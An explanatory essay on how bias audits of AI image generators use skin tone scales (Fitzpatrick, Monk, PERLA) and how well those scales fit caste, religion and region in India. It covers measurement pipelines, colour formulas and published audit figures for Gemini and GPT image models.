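# Skin tone as the default measure of bias in AI image generators, and its fit with caste, religion, region and dress

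## Background: bias audits of image generators, skin tone scales and caste

An image generator, or text-to-image model, is an AI model that makes a picture from a written prompt. A bias audit tests which people appear in those pictures, and in what roles, when the prompt doesn't specify this. Auditors run the same prompts many times, sort the people in the images by some characteristic (the axis of the audit), and compare the results with a standard. Most audits use gender, race or skin tone. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) grouped biases under gender, skin tone and "geo-culture", the favouring of some countries and cultures over others. Of the 36 papers it reviewed, 32 dealt with gender and only 6 with geo-culture. The survey had no heading for caste, a hereditary ranking of groups that exists mainly in South Asia.

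People in a given society may rank and recognise one another by caste, religion, region or dress. Does a skin tone score capture these differences? If not, what could auditors measure instead from an image alone?

### What auditors count

Auditors often use Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released openly in 2022, because anyone can run it. *Interpretations, Representations, and Stereotypes of Caste within Text-to-Image Generators* (Ghosh, 2024) describes how it works. One component turns the prompt into numbers. The generator then starts from random visual noise. A second component, guided by the prompt, estimates how much noise to remove, and the program subtracts it. This cycle runs 50 times by default on the web version. A final component converts the result into pixels. The model learned from about five billion pairs of images and text from the open internet.

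Each run starts from new random noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture every time. A single picture of a pale doctor is therefore of almost no use to an auditor, who would learn a good deal from finding that ninety out of a hundred generated doctors are pale.

In *DALL-EVAL*, for example, Cho, Zala and Bansal (2022) combined "a man", "a woman" and "a person" with 83 professions and added the three phrases on their own, which made 252 prompts. Prompts that begin with "a person", such as "a person who works as a nurse", are neutral, meaning that they name no demographic trait. Each generator produced nine images per prompt, or 2,268 in total. Software then labelled the person in each image by gender, skin tone and 15 other attributes, such as whether the person wears a suit or a skirt.

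The last step reduces the labels to a single number. For gender, Cho and colleagues measured how far the share of men and the share of women each were from one half, then averaged the two distances. An even split scores 0, and a set of images showing only men scores 0.5. The generator minDALL-E scored 0.20 and Stable Diffusion scored 0.36. They calculated the skin tone score the same way, but with ten categories instead of two and after more image processing.

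Equal shares are only one possible reference distribution, the mix of people that an audit treats as the standard. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) instead compares the racial mix in generated images with US census figures. The choice of reference can change an audit's conclusion. If a generator draws one engineer in five as a woman, its output is far from equal shares but may be close to the actual workforce. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of such audits, therefore reserves the word "fairness" for studies that state a norm or threshold, and uses "bias" only for the measured gap.

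Ghosh, following earlier work by Barocas and colleagues, separates two kinds of harm. Allocative harm occurs when people lose a job, a loan or some other resource because of their group. Representational harm occurs when pictures leave a group out or lead viewers to think less of it. Ghosh lists five forms of representational harm: stereotyping, disparagement, dehumanisation, erasure, and worse output quality for some groups than for others. One example, from earlier audits cited in *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), is the scarcity of darker-skinned people in pictures of admired or high-status roles.

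Counting detects some of these forms better than others. It detects erasure directly, as a share near zero, but it detects stereotyping only if auditors break the count down by role or setting, as Cho and colleagues did with professions. It would miss a demeaning picture of a group that appears in the right numbers.

### How skin tone became an axis

The oldest scale in use is the Fitzpatrick scale, which the dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised in 1975 to predict how patients' skin would respond to ultraviolet light. As Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) recount in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, it began with four types and later gained two darker ones to include people of Asian, Indian and African heritage. The types range from I, which "burns easily, never tans", to VI, which "never burns, tans profusely". A person's type depended on hair,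 eyes and past sunburn as well as skin colour, so it is a rather weak guide to how dark someone looks. The scale also makes finer distinctions among light skins than among dark ones.

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) used the Fitzpatrick skin type scale to test three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph of the face. They found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two existing collections of test photographs, so they built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each face's Fitzpatrick type, and they counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They chose skin type over race partly because racial categories change from country to country. They also acknowledged that the scale is skewed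 towards light skin, and called it a starting point.

The method became famous when Buolamwini and Gebru reported that the programs misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women in up to 34.7% of cases, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. An average over all faces would have hidden most of that difference.

*Gender Shades*, though, tested whether software works on real faces, where skin tone matters physically as well as socially because default camera settings expose light skin better. An audit of an image generator looks at who gets depicted. Since no camera is involved, skin tone matters there mainly because of the social meaning people attach to it.

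Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist who studies how skin tone affects people's lives, developed the next scale. He began work on it after his wife became pregnant in 2019 and the couple wondered what skin tone their child would have, and she suggested that he develop a comprehensive scale, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Teaching algorithms about skin tones* (2022). Google released the Monk Skin Tone (MST) scale on 11 May 2022, the date of PetaPixel's *Google is Further Improving Skin Tone Representation Across its Products* (2022). The scale has ten steps, from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

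Google explains in *A closer look at the research* that it settled on ten shades as a compromise, with enough for people to find themselves on the scale but few enough for human raters to use reliably. Monk and Google surveyed thousands of adults in the United States, who felt better represented by the new scale than by Fitzpatrick's, and about as well represented as by the beauty industry's longer scales. Google planned to take the scale to more countries afterwards.

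Schumann and colleagues, including Monk, who designed the scale, write that its colours and gradations were meant to capture "ethnoracial diversity in skin tone across the Americas", including variation within and across racial groups in the United States "(and potentially beyond)". Worldwide use therefore goes beyond the population for which Monk chose the ten shades, though this doesn't show that the scale works badly in Lagos or Chennai.

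Cho and colleagues first posted *DALL-EVAL* in February 2022, three months before the Monk scale's release. Their 2023 version uses the scale. To their knowledge, nobody had measured gender and skin tone bias in image generators over such a wide range of prompts before.

A third scale, PERLA, is named after the Project on Ethnicity and Race in Latin America, which began in 2008 by its own account. In the project's national surveys, interviewers rated each respondent's face against a palette of eleven tones, from 1 (lightest) to 11 (darkest), without showing them the palette. According to PERLA's *The Color Palette*, the colours came from internet photographs. The team field-tested the palette to check that it covered the skin tones interviewers met.

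PERLA scores need some care. Wells (2026), in *Implementing the PERLA Skin Tone Scale in the GSS*, reports that two versions of the palette had circulated, one official and one on a Princeton website, with different light tones. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults, adopted the official eleven tones in 2024 and added the lightest tone from the other version, for a total of twelve. The steps between tones are also uneven. Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *How Well Do Contemporary and Historical Skin Color Rating Scales*, measured the swatches on a lightness scale of 0 to 100 and found a drop of 15 points between tones 5 and 6 and no drop between tones 10 and 11. They used the Princeton palette, but both versions share tones 5 to 11, so the finding applies to both. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit that uses all three scales, reports PERLA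 with higher values as lighter, the reverse of the official order, so readers need to reverse one set of averages before comparing its results with those of a Latin American survey.

### Skin tone, race, ethnicity and colourism

Skin tone is how light or dark a person's skin looks. Race is a social classification of people by ancestry and appearance, and its categories differ between countries and periods. Ethnicity means belonging to a people through descent, language, religion or custom. Colourism is unequal treatment based on how light or dark a person's skin is, and it can occur within a single racial, ethnic or caste group as well as between groups.

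Latin America illustrates why researchers measure skin colour separately from racial category. Telles et al. (2014), in *Pigmentocracies*, analysed educational inequality in eight countries there using both the interviewer's rating of skin colour and the respondent's census category. They worried that census categories alone would miss much of the inequality, because the boundaries between categories are blurred and people within one category vary widely in colour. Categories are firmer in the United States, but colour still matters within them. According to slides on the National Academies website, which draw on work by Monk among others, socioeconomic inequality along the colour range among African Americans is as large as that between African Americans and white Americans as a whole.

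AI researchers are often less careful. *Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) reviewed 50 computer vision papers that label skin tone and found that a significant number conflate it with race. In a small example, the survey by Wan and colleagues compares the share of "inmates" that Stable Diffusion drew with dark skin, over 80%, with the share of people of colour in US prisons, less than half. The generator may well exaggerate the share of dark-skinned inmates, but the gap between these figures doesn't show by how much, because "people of colour" is a racial category that includes many light-skinned people.

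### Caste

Caste is based on descent, rules about whom one may marry, and traditional occupation. The English word covers two Indian terms, *varna* and *jati*. Ghosh treats them as equivalents, but most scholars distinguish them.

Varna is the scheme of four ranks in the old Sanskrit texts: Brahmins (priests), Kshatriyas (rulers and warriors), Vaishyas (traders) and Shudras (labourers). Ghosh traces it to the Rigveda, a Hindu scripture of around 1500 BC, and its formal link with occupations to a later text, the Manusmriti. Jati is the group a person is born into, and families usually arrange marriages within it. There are thousands of jatis, many of them confined to one region or language, and local people often dispute how they rank. A Brahmin from Kashmir and a Brahmin from Tamil Nadu share a varna but belong to different jatis. An auditor can easily include all four varnas in a set of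 prompts, but could hardly include every jati.

The Dalits are outside the four varnas. Others formerly treated their castes as "untouchable" and confined them to work such as sewage and sanitation, and many members of these castes call themselves Dalits. The Adivasis, India's Indigenous peoples, are strictly tribes rather than castes, though Ghosh groups them with Shudras and Dalits as caste-oppressed.

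Indian law uses its own categories. The Scheduled Castes correspond roughly to the Dalits, and the Scheduled Tribes to the Adivasis. The Other Backward Classes are many other communities that the state considers socially and educationally disadvantaged, many of them Shudra by varna. Members of all these categories can claim reservations, which are fixed shares of public jobs and of places in higher education. Ghosh writes that the reserved share in the government and public sector came to 49.5% after the report of the Mandal Commission. Each category includes many jatis, and the lists vary by state, so the same community can have a different official status in different states. A 1955 law made the practice of untouchability a crime, but caste discrimination persists in India and among emigrants. In 2023 Seattle became the first US city to add caste to its anti-discrimination law.

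The varna scheme comes from Hindu texts, but caste also exists among Indians of other religions. Many Indian Muslims distinguish Ashraf families, who claim noble or foreign ancestry, from the descendants of converts from artisan and Dalit castes. Some Christian congregations have seated and buried Dalit members separately. A presidential order of 1950, with later amendments, limits Scheduled Caste status to Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists, so a Dalit who converts to Christianity or Islam loses that status, even though neighbours still regard them as Dalit. Many Muslim communities and some Dalit Christian ones are instead listed as Other Backward Classes.

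In daily life the most common clue to caste is the surname, which a generated picture lacks. Sharma and Mukherjee are usually Brahmin names, but people of many castes use Singh and Kumar, so those reveal very little. In Tamil Nadu many people use a father's initial instead of a caste name, and some families elsewhere have taken a neutral surname so that strangers can't identify their caste. A surname that reveals a family's caste in Bihar may also mean nothing to an employer in Kerala.

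## How a skin tone score is made, and what recent generators score

A skin tone score reduces the colours of many thousands of pixels to one number. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, by Roberto Balestri of the University of Bologna, describes the steps and applies them to two commercial generators, so it is a useful example. The steps matter more for generated images than for photographs. A dermatologist can check a photograph against the patient's arm, but a generated person has no real skin to check, so their skin tone is only what the procedure calculates from the pixels.

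### From picture to number

Suppose Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image answers the prompt "a person, photorealistic" with a portrait of a woman in warm evening light. The light makes her skin darker and yellower than it would be at noon, so Balestri's program first corrects the colours of the whole picture. It evens out the contrast in lightness region by region, then blends the result half and half with the original to avoid exaggerating the texture of her face. To adjust the white balance, it leaves out the face, treats the brightest pixels in the background as white, and shifts the colours of the whole picture to match. Common methods instead assume that the colours of a scene average out to grey, which fails when a face fills much of the frame. Balestri's method presumably works well in front of a pale wall, but in front of a bright yellow wall it would correct for the paint as if it were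 yellow light and turn the woman's face too blue.

Next, software finds the face, or the largest face if there are several, and turns it upright. A second program places 468 landmarks on it and draws an outline around the cheeks, jaw and bridge of the nose. It removes the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth but keeps any blush on the cheeks. The landmarks stop below the hairline, so the program extends the outline up the forehead in a tapering shape meant to avoid the hair.

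The remaining pixels still vary a lot in colour, from a shiny patch on the nose to a shadow under the jaw. The program sorts them into four groups of similar colour using k-means clustering, which assigns each pixel to the group with the nearest average colour, recalculates the averages, and repeats until they settle. It keeps the largest group, plus the second largest if the first has less than 36% of the pixels, and averages their colours, weighted by group size. This usually excludes glare and deep shadow, but it may also exclude well over half of the visible skin.

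*GLEaN* (Ding, Bent and Wendell, 2026) used a shorter procedure, taking the median colour of the masked skin without clustering. It scored only one face per prompt, a composite in which each pixel is the median of that pixel across all the portraits for the prompt. The study covered 40 prompts with Stable Diffusion XL, an older generator. The composites for criminal and marginalised identities were darker than the rest and those for white-collar jobs were lighter, and the type of identity accounted for 59% of the variation in skin tone. A composite is easy for the public to understand, but it hides how much skin tone varies between portraits of the same prompt. A generator that gives every doctor the same skin tone could get the same score as one that draws doctors in many tones with the same median.

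### Colour distance and the typology angle

Balestri's program does the clustering and the final matching in CIELAB, which describes a colour with three numbers. L* is lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white). The other two are a*, which runs from green to red, and b*, which runs from blue to yellow. The simplest measure of the difference between two colours is the straight-line distance between them:

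ΔE = √[(L₁* − L₂*)² + (a₁* − a₂*)² + (b₁* − b₂*)²]

If the woman's representative colour has L* = 68, a* = 10 and b* = 20, she scores 5, because step 5 is the closest of the ten Monk steps. *Monastic Color Reproduction* (Cheng, 2024) gives the CIELAB values of step 5 as (77.9, 3.5, 23.1) and step 6 as (55.1, 7.8, 26.7). Her distance from step 5 is √(9.9² + 6.5² + 3.1²), or about 12.2, and from step 6 it is √(12.9² + 2.2² + 6.7²), or about 14.7. The other steps are further away.

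Balestri names this formula in one passage and a newer one, CIEDE2000, in another. CIEDE2000 gives less weight to differences in lightness when the colours are very light or very dark. The two formulas can give different steps for a face near the border between two steps, as this one is.

The steps of the Monk scale are very uneven. Cheng calculated a distance of 2.7 between steps 1 and 2 but 23.4 between steps 5 and 6, and found that step 3 is slightly lighter than step 2. An average Monk score treats the steps as equal, so it rises by one whether a generator's faces move from 1 to 2 or from 5 to 6, though the second change looks much larger.

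The light half of the scale is also very light. In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) measured the skin of more than 1,700 volunteers in the United States with a colorimeter, a hand-held sensor that lights a small patch of skin and records its colour. Their readings ran from about 30 to 70 on L*. Monk steps 1 to 5 all have an L* above 77, so each is lighter than any skin in that sample. Faces can still score 2 or 3 because a camera or a generator can render skin lighter than a colorimeter would measure it. A fairly pale face can easily score 5, so that score doesn't mean a medium brown.

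Many auditors calculate the Individual Typology Angle (ITA) instead of, or before, matching a colour to a scale. Barrett and colleagues found it to be the most popular automatic measure among papers that gave few details of their procedure. The formula is:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

The last factor converts the result to degrees, and a higher angle means lighter skin. For the woman above, arctan(18/20) gives 42°. *Beyond Skin Tone* (Thong, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) cites a common rule that angles above 28° correspond to Fitzpatrick types I to III, so she counts as light. By the same formula, Monk step 5 has an angle of about 50° and step 6 about 11°. The 28° cutoff therefore falls between these two steps, which puts half of the Monk scale on the light side.

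The angle's inventors meant it for studying how white people's skin tans, and they acknowledged that it leaves out a*, which they thought would be needed to measure other populations' skin. The angle also mixes lightness with yellowness. If the woman's b* were 12 instead of 20, her angle would rise from 42° to 56° although her skin would be no lighter. Below an L* of 50 the effect reverses, and skin that is less yellow counts as darker. Balestri did not use the angle.

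### What Gemini and GPT draw for "a person"

Balestri tested Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as they stood on 28 January 2026. The prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Each generator produced 400 images per prompt with its default settings, for a total of 3,200. Balestri measured skin tone and also used DeepFace software to estimate each person's race and gender.

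DeepFace classified 95.9% of Gemini's people and 96.9% of GPT's as white, or 96.4% overall. It classified none of Gemini's 1,600 people as Black or Asian, and 38 of GPT's as Black and 6 as Asian. The two generators went in opposite directions on gender, as the table shows. The last row averages the four prompts, which had equal numbers of images.

| Prompt | GPT: mean Monk score | GPT: women | Gemini: mean Monk score | Gemini: women |
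|---|---|---|---|---|
| a human being | 3.50 | 0.8% | 4.16 | 86.5% |
| a person | 3.52 | 36.2% | 5.14 | 99.0% |
| an individual | 3.85 | 8.0% | 4.46 | 89.8% |
| someone | 3.42 | 72.5% | 4.49 | 99.5% |
| All four | 3.57 | 29.4% | 4.56 | 93.7% |

Almost everyone Gemini drew was labelled "white", yet the average Monk score was 4.56 out of 10, and 5.14 for the prompt "a person". The standard deviation for that prompt was only 0.61, so most of the faces must have scored 5 or very close to it. The same pictures might suggest medium-toned people of various origins to someone who saw only the Monk scores, and very pale people to someone who saw only the race labels.

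The spacing of the Monk scale partly explains this, since a fairly pale face can score 5. The other two scales place Gemini's people somewhat further towards the light end. With PERLA restored to its official light-to-dark order, Gemini's average for "a person" is about 4.2 out of 11 and GPT's is about 3.1. On the Fitzpatrick scale, 82% of Gemini's images for that prompt were types I to III, though 17.5% were type IV, which Buolamwini and Gebru counted as darker. "White" is also a broad label, and software that guesses race can use face shape and hair as well as skin.

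Faces given the same race label can also differ widely in tone. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* compared generated faces with US census figures. It averaged the skin pixels in each picture and reported L* directly, without using a skin tone scale. Among faces that its software labelled Black, the average L* was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, 48.0 for Flux Schnell and 50.1 for Imagen 4 Fast. The gap between Stable Diffusion and Imagen is almost half of the range that Cook and colleagues measured in real skin, but a count of Black faces would not show it.

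Stable Diffusion also had the most varied skin tones of the three generators, but its racial mix was the furthest from the census. The auditors measured this gap with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each racial group's share of the images and its share in the census. The measure runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Stable Diffusion averaged 0.45, while the other two averaged 0.31.

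The race labels need as much caution as the tone scores. In that audit, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the faces, and two members of the team labelled a sample of 300 to check it. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.79 between the two people and averaged 0.72 between a person and the software. For the label "Hispanic", a similar measure fell to 0.46, and the software often gave that label to faces the people labelled white.

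### Make-up and lighting

Gemini's average Monk score was about one step darker than GPT's. Balestri suspects that make-up accounts for some of the difference. The generators often gave women blush, contouring and other warm-toned make-up, and the mask doesn't remove make-up on the cheeks. They more often drew men in flat or cool light, which makes skin look paler. Gemini drew mostly women and GPT mostly men, so make-up could have darkened Gemini's average score relative to GPT's.

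The prompt averages only partly support this. GPT drew hardly any women for "a human being" and 72.5% women for "someone", yet its average score for "someone" was slightly lighter. Gemini's average scores for "someone" and "an individual" were nearly the same, although the share of women differed by ten percentage points. Make-up may still have darkened individual faces, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the generators.

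Balestri reports that warm light and film-like colours darken the raw measurements, so an auditor who doesn't correct for them will count too few light-skinned people. Earlier experiments cited by Balestri found that lighting, camera and background can shift a person's apparent tone by more than one step on the Monk scale, which is about the size of the gap between Gemini and GPT.

The census audit dealt with lighting through its prompts, which all asked for a standard ID photo with a clean background and no artistic effects. This removes much of the problem before any measurement, but the results then describe ID photos, which few users ask for. Balestri's pictures are closer to what people see, though they need a lighting correction that may go wrong.

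### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card*, published on 25 March 2025, reports skin tone results for the image generator built into GPT-4o. A system card is a developer's report of its own tests of a model at release. OpenAI used two sets of neutral prompts, one asking for an individual, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", and the other for a group, such as three construction workers. It generated 20 sets of results per prompt, sorted skin tones into four classes, and compared the new generator with the older DALL-E 3.

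| Prompts | Generator | Light | Medium | Dark | Very dark | Entropy | Prompts with varied tones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | DALL-E 3 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0.18 | 61% |
| Individuals | 4o | 59% | 29% | 12% | 0% | 0.50 | 96% |
| Groups | DALL-E 3 | 88% | 9% | 3% | 0% | 0.26 | 89% |
| Groups | 4o | 62% | 24% | 15% | 0% | 0.61 | 100% |

The new generator drew a wider range of skin tones. Among individuals, light skin fell from 90% to 59% and dark skin rose from zero to 12%. Both generators drew almost no very dark-skinned people.

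In the last column, OpenAI counted a prompt as varied if at least one of the 20 results fell outside the most common class. A prompt that produced nineteen light-skinned doctors and one medium-toned doctor would count as varied. The figure of 96% therefore shows that the generator rarely draws the same tone every time, but it is weak evidence that the tones were balanced.

Shannon entropy is a better guide to balance. It measures how unpredictable the next result is: 0 if everyone falls into one class, and higher the more evenly people spread over the classes. With p standing for the share of each class, the formula is:

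H = −Σ p log₂ p

For the new generator's individuals, light skin contributes 0.59 × 0.761 = 0.449, medium skin 0.29 × 1.786 = 0.518 and dark skin 0.12 × 3.059 = 0.367. The empty class contributes nothing, so the sum is 1.334. Four equal classes would give 2, so we divide by 2 to put the result on OpenAI's scale from 0 to 1. This gives about 0.67, well above the 0.50 that OpenAI reports.

Both numbers can be right. OpenAI describes calculating the class shares for each prompt separately, and the average entropy of single prompts can be much lower than the entropy of all the images together. For example, if a generator draws 20 light-skinned doctors and 20 dark-skinned janitors, each prompt has an entropy of 0, because all its images show the same skin tone, so the average is also 0. The 40 images together are half light and half dark, which gives 0.5 on the scaled measure. The pooled figure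 makes the generator look fairly diverse, even though it always ties skin colour to occupation.

OpenAI's other numbers fit this explanation. The shares for groups are almost the same as those for individuals and also give a pooled entropy of about 0.67, but OpenAI reports 0.61 for groups and 0.50 for individuals, a difference the pooled shares alone can't produce. If every prompt for an individual had the same odds of 59%, 29% and 12%, the chance of 20 light-skinned people in a row would be about 1 in 40,000, but 4% of the prompts produced only one tone class.

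The gap between 0.67 and 0.50 is therefore a rough sign of how much skin tone depended on the prompt. A small part of it, perhaps 0.04, probably arises because 20 images tend to show slightly less variety than the generator can produce. The rest could reflect stereotypes about occupations, but OpenAI gives no results for individual prompts, so readers can't tell which people the generator drew lighter or darker.

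The gap is much wider for gender. The new generator's individuals were 79% men and 21% women, which gives a pooled entropy of 0.74, while OpenAI reports 0.27. More than half of the prompts produced a single gender in all 20 results. Gender evidently depended on the prompt far more than skin tone did.

OpenAI also reports that 67% of the individuals drawn by the new generator were white, compared with 90% for DALL-E 3. Balestri found 97% for GPT Image 1.5, a later OpenAI generator. The difference between 67% and 97% doesn't show that OpenAI's generators came to draw a larger share of white people, because OpenAI used many descriptions of people, Balestri used four bare phrases, and they used different software to guess race. The same model could produce both figures if it drew mostly white people for "a person" but more Black people for certain jobs.

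OpenAI has not repeated these tests in its latest system cards. *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, report how well the company's filters block sexual, violent or hateful pictures, among others. They contain no results on gender, race or skin tone, so the public has to rely on outside audits for OpenAI's newest generators.

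### Disagreement between annotators

Some auditors ask people to judge skin tone instead of measuring pixels. Of the 50 computer vision papers Barrett and colleagues reviewed, only nine described their procedure in detail, analysed how uncertain the labels were and reported how many people had each skin tone.

Barrett and colleagues then ran an experiment with 165 annotators in the United States, most of them white. Each annotator marked a lower and an upper limit for the skin tone in each of six pictures, with a wider range indicating more uncertainty. Annotators used either the Fitzpatrick or the Monk scale, arranged from light to dark or from dark to light. They judged either portraits or medical photographs of skin that showed little or none of the face.

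Annotators agreed more about portraits than about pictures of skin alone, but the choice of scale made no significant difference to their agreement. They generally gave narrower ranges, indicating more certainty, when the dark end of the scale came first.

Annotators agree more about skin tone when they can see a face. Barrett and colleagues point out that a face also gives clues to race, so annotators may agree because they share expectations about race rather than because they judge the skin more accurately. Their experiment couldn't test this, because they had no independent measurement of the skin in the pictures.

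### Ratings against colorimeter readings

Cook and colleagues did have one. In a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, they asked 1,523 people to rate portraits of four Black and four white volunteers whose skin they had already measured. Raters placed the white volunteers about two Monk steps lighter than the Black volunteers even after the analysis allowed for measured lightness. The effect was as large as a real difference of 17.6 units of L*, in a population whose skin spans about 40. Asian, Black, Hispanic and white raters all showed it, so recruiting a more diverse group of annotators would not remove it. (Schumann and colleagues found that ratings also vary with the annotator's country.)

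The sample was only eight faces, all either Black or white. The result still fits earlier laboratory work, and an error of two Monk steps is twice the difference that Balestri measured between Gemini and GPT. Those images were a few thousand faces, nearly all of which looked white, and human annotators might have scored them noticeably lighter than the software did.

In an earlier part of the study, volunteers rated their own skin. Those who saw the Monk scale on a white background rated themselves about 0.7 steps lighter than those who saw it on grey. The colours they chose also matched their measured skin poorly at the light end of the scale, as expected with swatches lighter than anyone's skin. Cook and colleagues propose a replacement scale with colours based on 2,517 measured faces. It matched colorimeter readings better but didn't remove the effect of race. Its inventors tested it themselves.

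Camera differences affected human ratings less than pixel measurements. Cook and colleagues showed raters photographs of the same faces from three cameras. Between the darkest and lightest camera, the faces differed by about 23 units of L*, but the ratings shifted by only about 5 units. Raters apparently noticed when a picture was dark and allowed for it. Software like Balestri's needs colour correction to make a similar adjustment, but it assigns the nearest step on the scale without regard to the person's apparent race.

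Even a perfect instrument would leave some error, because skin tone varies across a single face. In the colorimeter readings, the two sides of a person's face differed by 3.5 on average, which is more than the distance between Monk steps 1 and 2. A viewer probably couldn't see a change in a generator's average score from 1.4 to 1.7.

### Hue

A scale from light to dark also leaves out whether skin is more red or more yellow. Thong and colleagues, at Sony AI and the University of Tokyo, measure this with the hue angle:

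h = arctan(b* / a*)

The result is in degrees, from 0° for pure red to 90° for pure yellow. The woman in the earlier example has a hue angle of arctan(20/10), or 63°. A second woman with the same L* of 68, but an a* of 17 and a b* of 14, has a hue angle of 39° and looks distinctly pinker. The two colours are 9.2 apart, more than three times the distance between Monk steps 1 and 2, but both are nearest to step 5, so the women get the same score.

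Thong and colleagues counted skin as light if its L* was above 60 and as yellow if its hue angle was above 55°. They applied these thresholds to FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 face photographs from the internet, and to two older generators trained on it.

| Images | Light, red | Light, yellow | Dark, red | Dark, yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ photographs | 52.8% | 13.4% | 29.1% | 4.7% |
| StyleGAN3 | 53.1% | 13.5% | 28.7% | 4.8% |
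| P2 | 53.3% | 12.0% | 30.1% | 4.6% |

About two thirds of the generated people had light skin, but more than four fifths had reddish skin, a stronger imbalance that an audit of lightness alone would miss. According to Thong and colleagues, some ethnic groups have similar skin lightness but different hue, so a generator could leave out most people of one group without much change in its Monk scores. These two generators only produce faces and take no prompts, and their proportions may not hold for current generators. An auditor who saves the CIELAB values can calculate hue from them without taking new measurements.

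Thong and colleagues also found that skin colour can affect the other labels in an audit. They used a generator to lighten the skin in 30,000 celebrity portraits, then ran commercial software that guesses gender. Amazon's program correctly identified 94.8% of the men in the original portraits but 90.7% in the lightened ones, where it labelled more of them as women. An auditor who uses such software to compare the skin tones of generated men and women may therefore find a difference that comes partly from errors in the gender labels.

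## The case for skin tone as a shared measure

Auditors who use skin tone scores generally know about these errors. They still prefer skin tone to the alternatives, especially race, because it can be measured from the picture itself. A doctor in an image generated by Gemini has no ancestry or self-reported race, but anyone can measure the color of the pixels that show her skin.

### Skin tone instead of race

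Cho and colleagues sort the people in their images by skin tone rather than race. They argue that race is a social and political category and that a person may belong to more than one race, so guessing it from appearance can easily go wrong. Skin tone is a continuous spectrum, which they divide into ten steps because a fine scale "can better reflect a diversity of communities" than a split into light and dark.

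Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues at Meta also chose skin tone over race in *FACET* (2023), a set of 32,000 photographs for testing whether vision software works equally well on different people. They left out race because it is "not a visually salient category", because race labels can make bias worse, and because a wrong label can distress the person in the photograph. Three trained annotators rated each person's skin tone, each choosing at least two neighbouring steps of the Monk scale. If they chose 4 and 5, 5 and 6, and 5 and 6 again, the record has one vote for 4, three for 5 and two for 6. The record keeps the annotators' uncertainty, which a single race label would hide.

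The argument about distress is weak for image generators, since a wrong label can't hurt a generated person. The argument about accuracy is stronger than it is for photographs, because a generated person has only the race that viewers perceive and can't state their own, as a person in a photograph could.

Skin tone can also reveal differences between generators that race labels miss, as it did with Gemini and GPT in Balestri's audit. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri calls skin tone "a critical axis of representation", partly because auditors can measure it on a continuous scale.

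Skin tone is also easy to score. Lin, Santosh and colleagues (2024) labelled more than 1.6 million faces for *AI-Face*, about 1.2 million of them generated. They had to train their own classifiers for gender and age because existing programs did poorly on generated faces. For skin tone, they used a simpler procedure than Balestri's. Trained software still has to find the face first, so their description of the procedure as needing no predictive model isn't quite true, but the step from pixels to score is arithmetic that anyone can check.

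However, scores that are easy to produce can be crude. About two thirds of those faces scored 5 or 6, which have the widest gap of any two neighbouring steps. The procedure that Lin and colleagues describe also does not correct for lighting.

The last advantage is that auditors can use the same program in every country. Auditors in Brazil and India could hardly agree on one list of races, but they could measure the same colours in the same way, though the results might not mean the same thing in both countries.

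### Colourism in different societies

Skin tone is useful as a shared measure only if it matters in every country where it is used. Its defenders point to colourism, or prejudice against darker skin. Courtney Heldreth, a social psychologist at Google, says that "persistent inequities exist globally" because of this prejudice. Monk writes in *Skin Tone and Medical Devices*, a set of slides, that colourism has "massive effects on inequality all around the world".

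Monk's figures are for US adults aged 25 to 44. The gap in education between light-skinned and dark-skinned African Americans was 15.4 months, compared with 10.2 months between Black and white Americans. The two figures come from different surveys, so their exact ratio means little, but the gap among African Americans is clearly large. *Colorism and immigrant earnings in the United States, 2015–2024* states that lighter skin brings advantages in "almost every culture or region", but the studies it reviews are mostly about people living in the United States, so they can't support such a broad claim by themselves.

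Trinidad and Tobago is a good place to test skin tone as a shared measure, because people of African and of Indian descent live there under the same institutions. *Reimagining “racial” stratification and inequality* used data on 8,159 people and compared each person's skin tone with the average for their own ethnic group. For each additional unit of darkness, the probability of having tertiary education fell by 1.7 percentage points among Afro-Trinidadians and Tobagonians, 2.9 points among people of mixed descent and 3.8 points among those of Indian descent. The difference between the African and Indian figures was statistically significant. An audit that only compared ethnic groups would miss all three effects, because they occur within each group.

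This is still a correlation. Lighter-skinned families may have been richer for generations and passed on both their money and their colour, without anyone discriminating against the respondents themselves. *Those who tan and those who don't* (Kricheli Katz, Regev and colleagues, 2020) avoided much of this problem by comparing the same people at different times. People whose skin tans were less likely to be employed after three weeks of stronger ultraviolet radiation where they lived, while people whose skin doesn't tan showed no such drop. Family background can't explain this, since it doesn't change from month to month. Sunny weather might affect employment in other ways, but it should then affect both groups.

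In India the evidence is strongest for marriage. Many families look for a bride or groom through newspaper advertisements that state what they want. In *India's Color Complex*, Utley and Darity examined how often people seeking brides and people seeking grooms mentioned skin shade in the *Sunday Times* advertisements from one day in March 2013. They treat a preference for light-skinned partners as a sign of colourism in a society, and suggest that light skin works as a form of capital, particularly for women.

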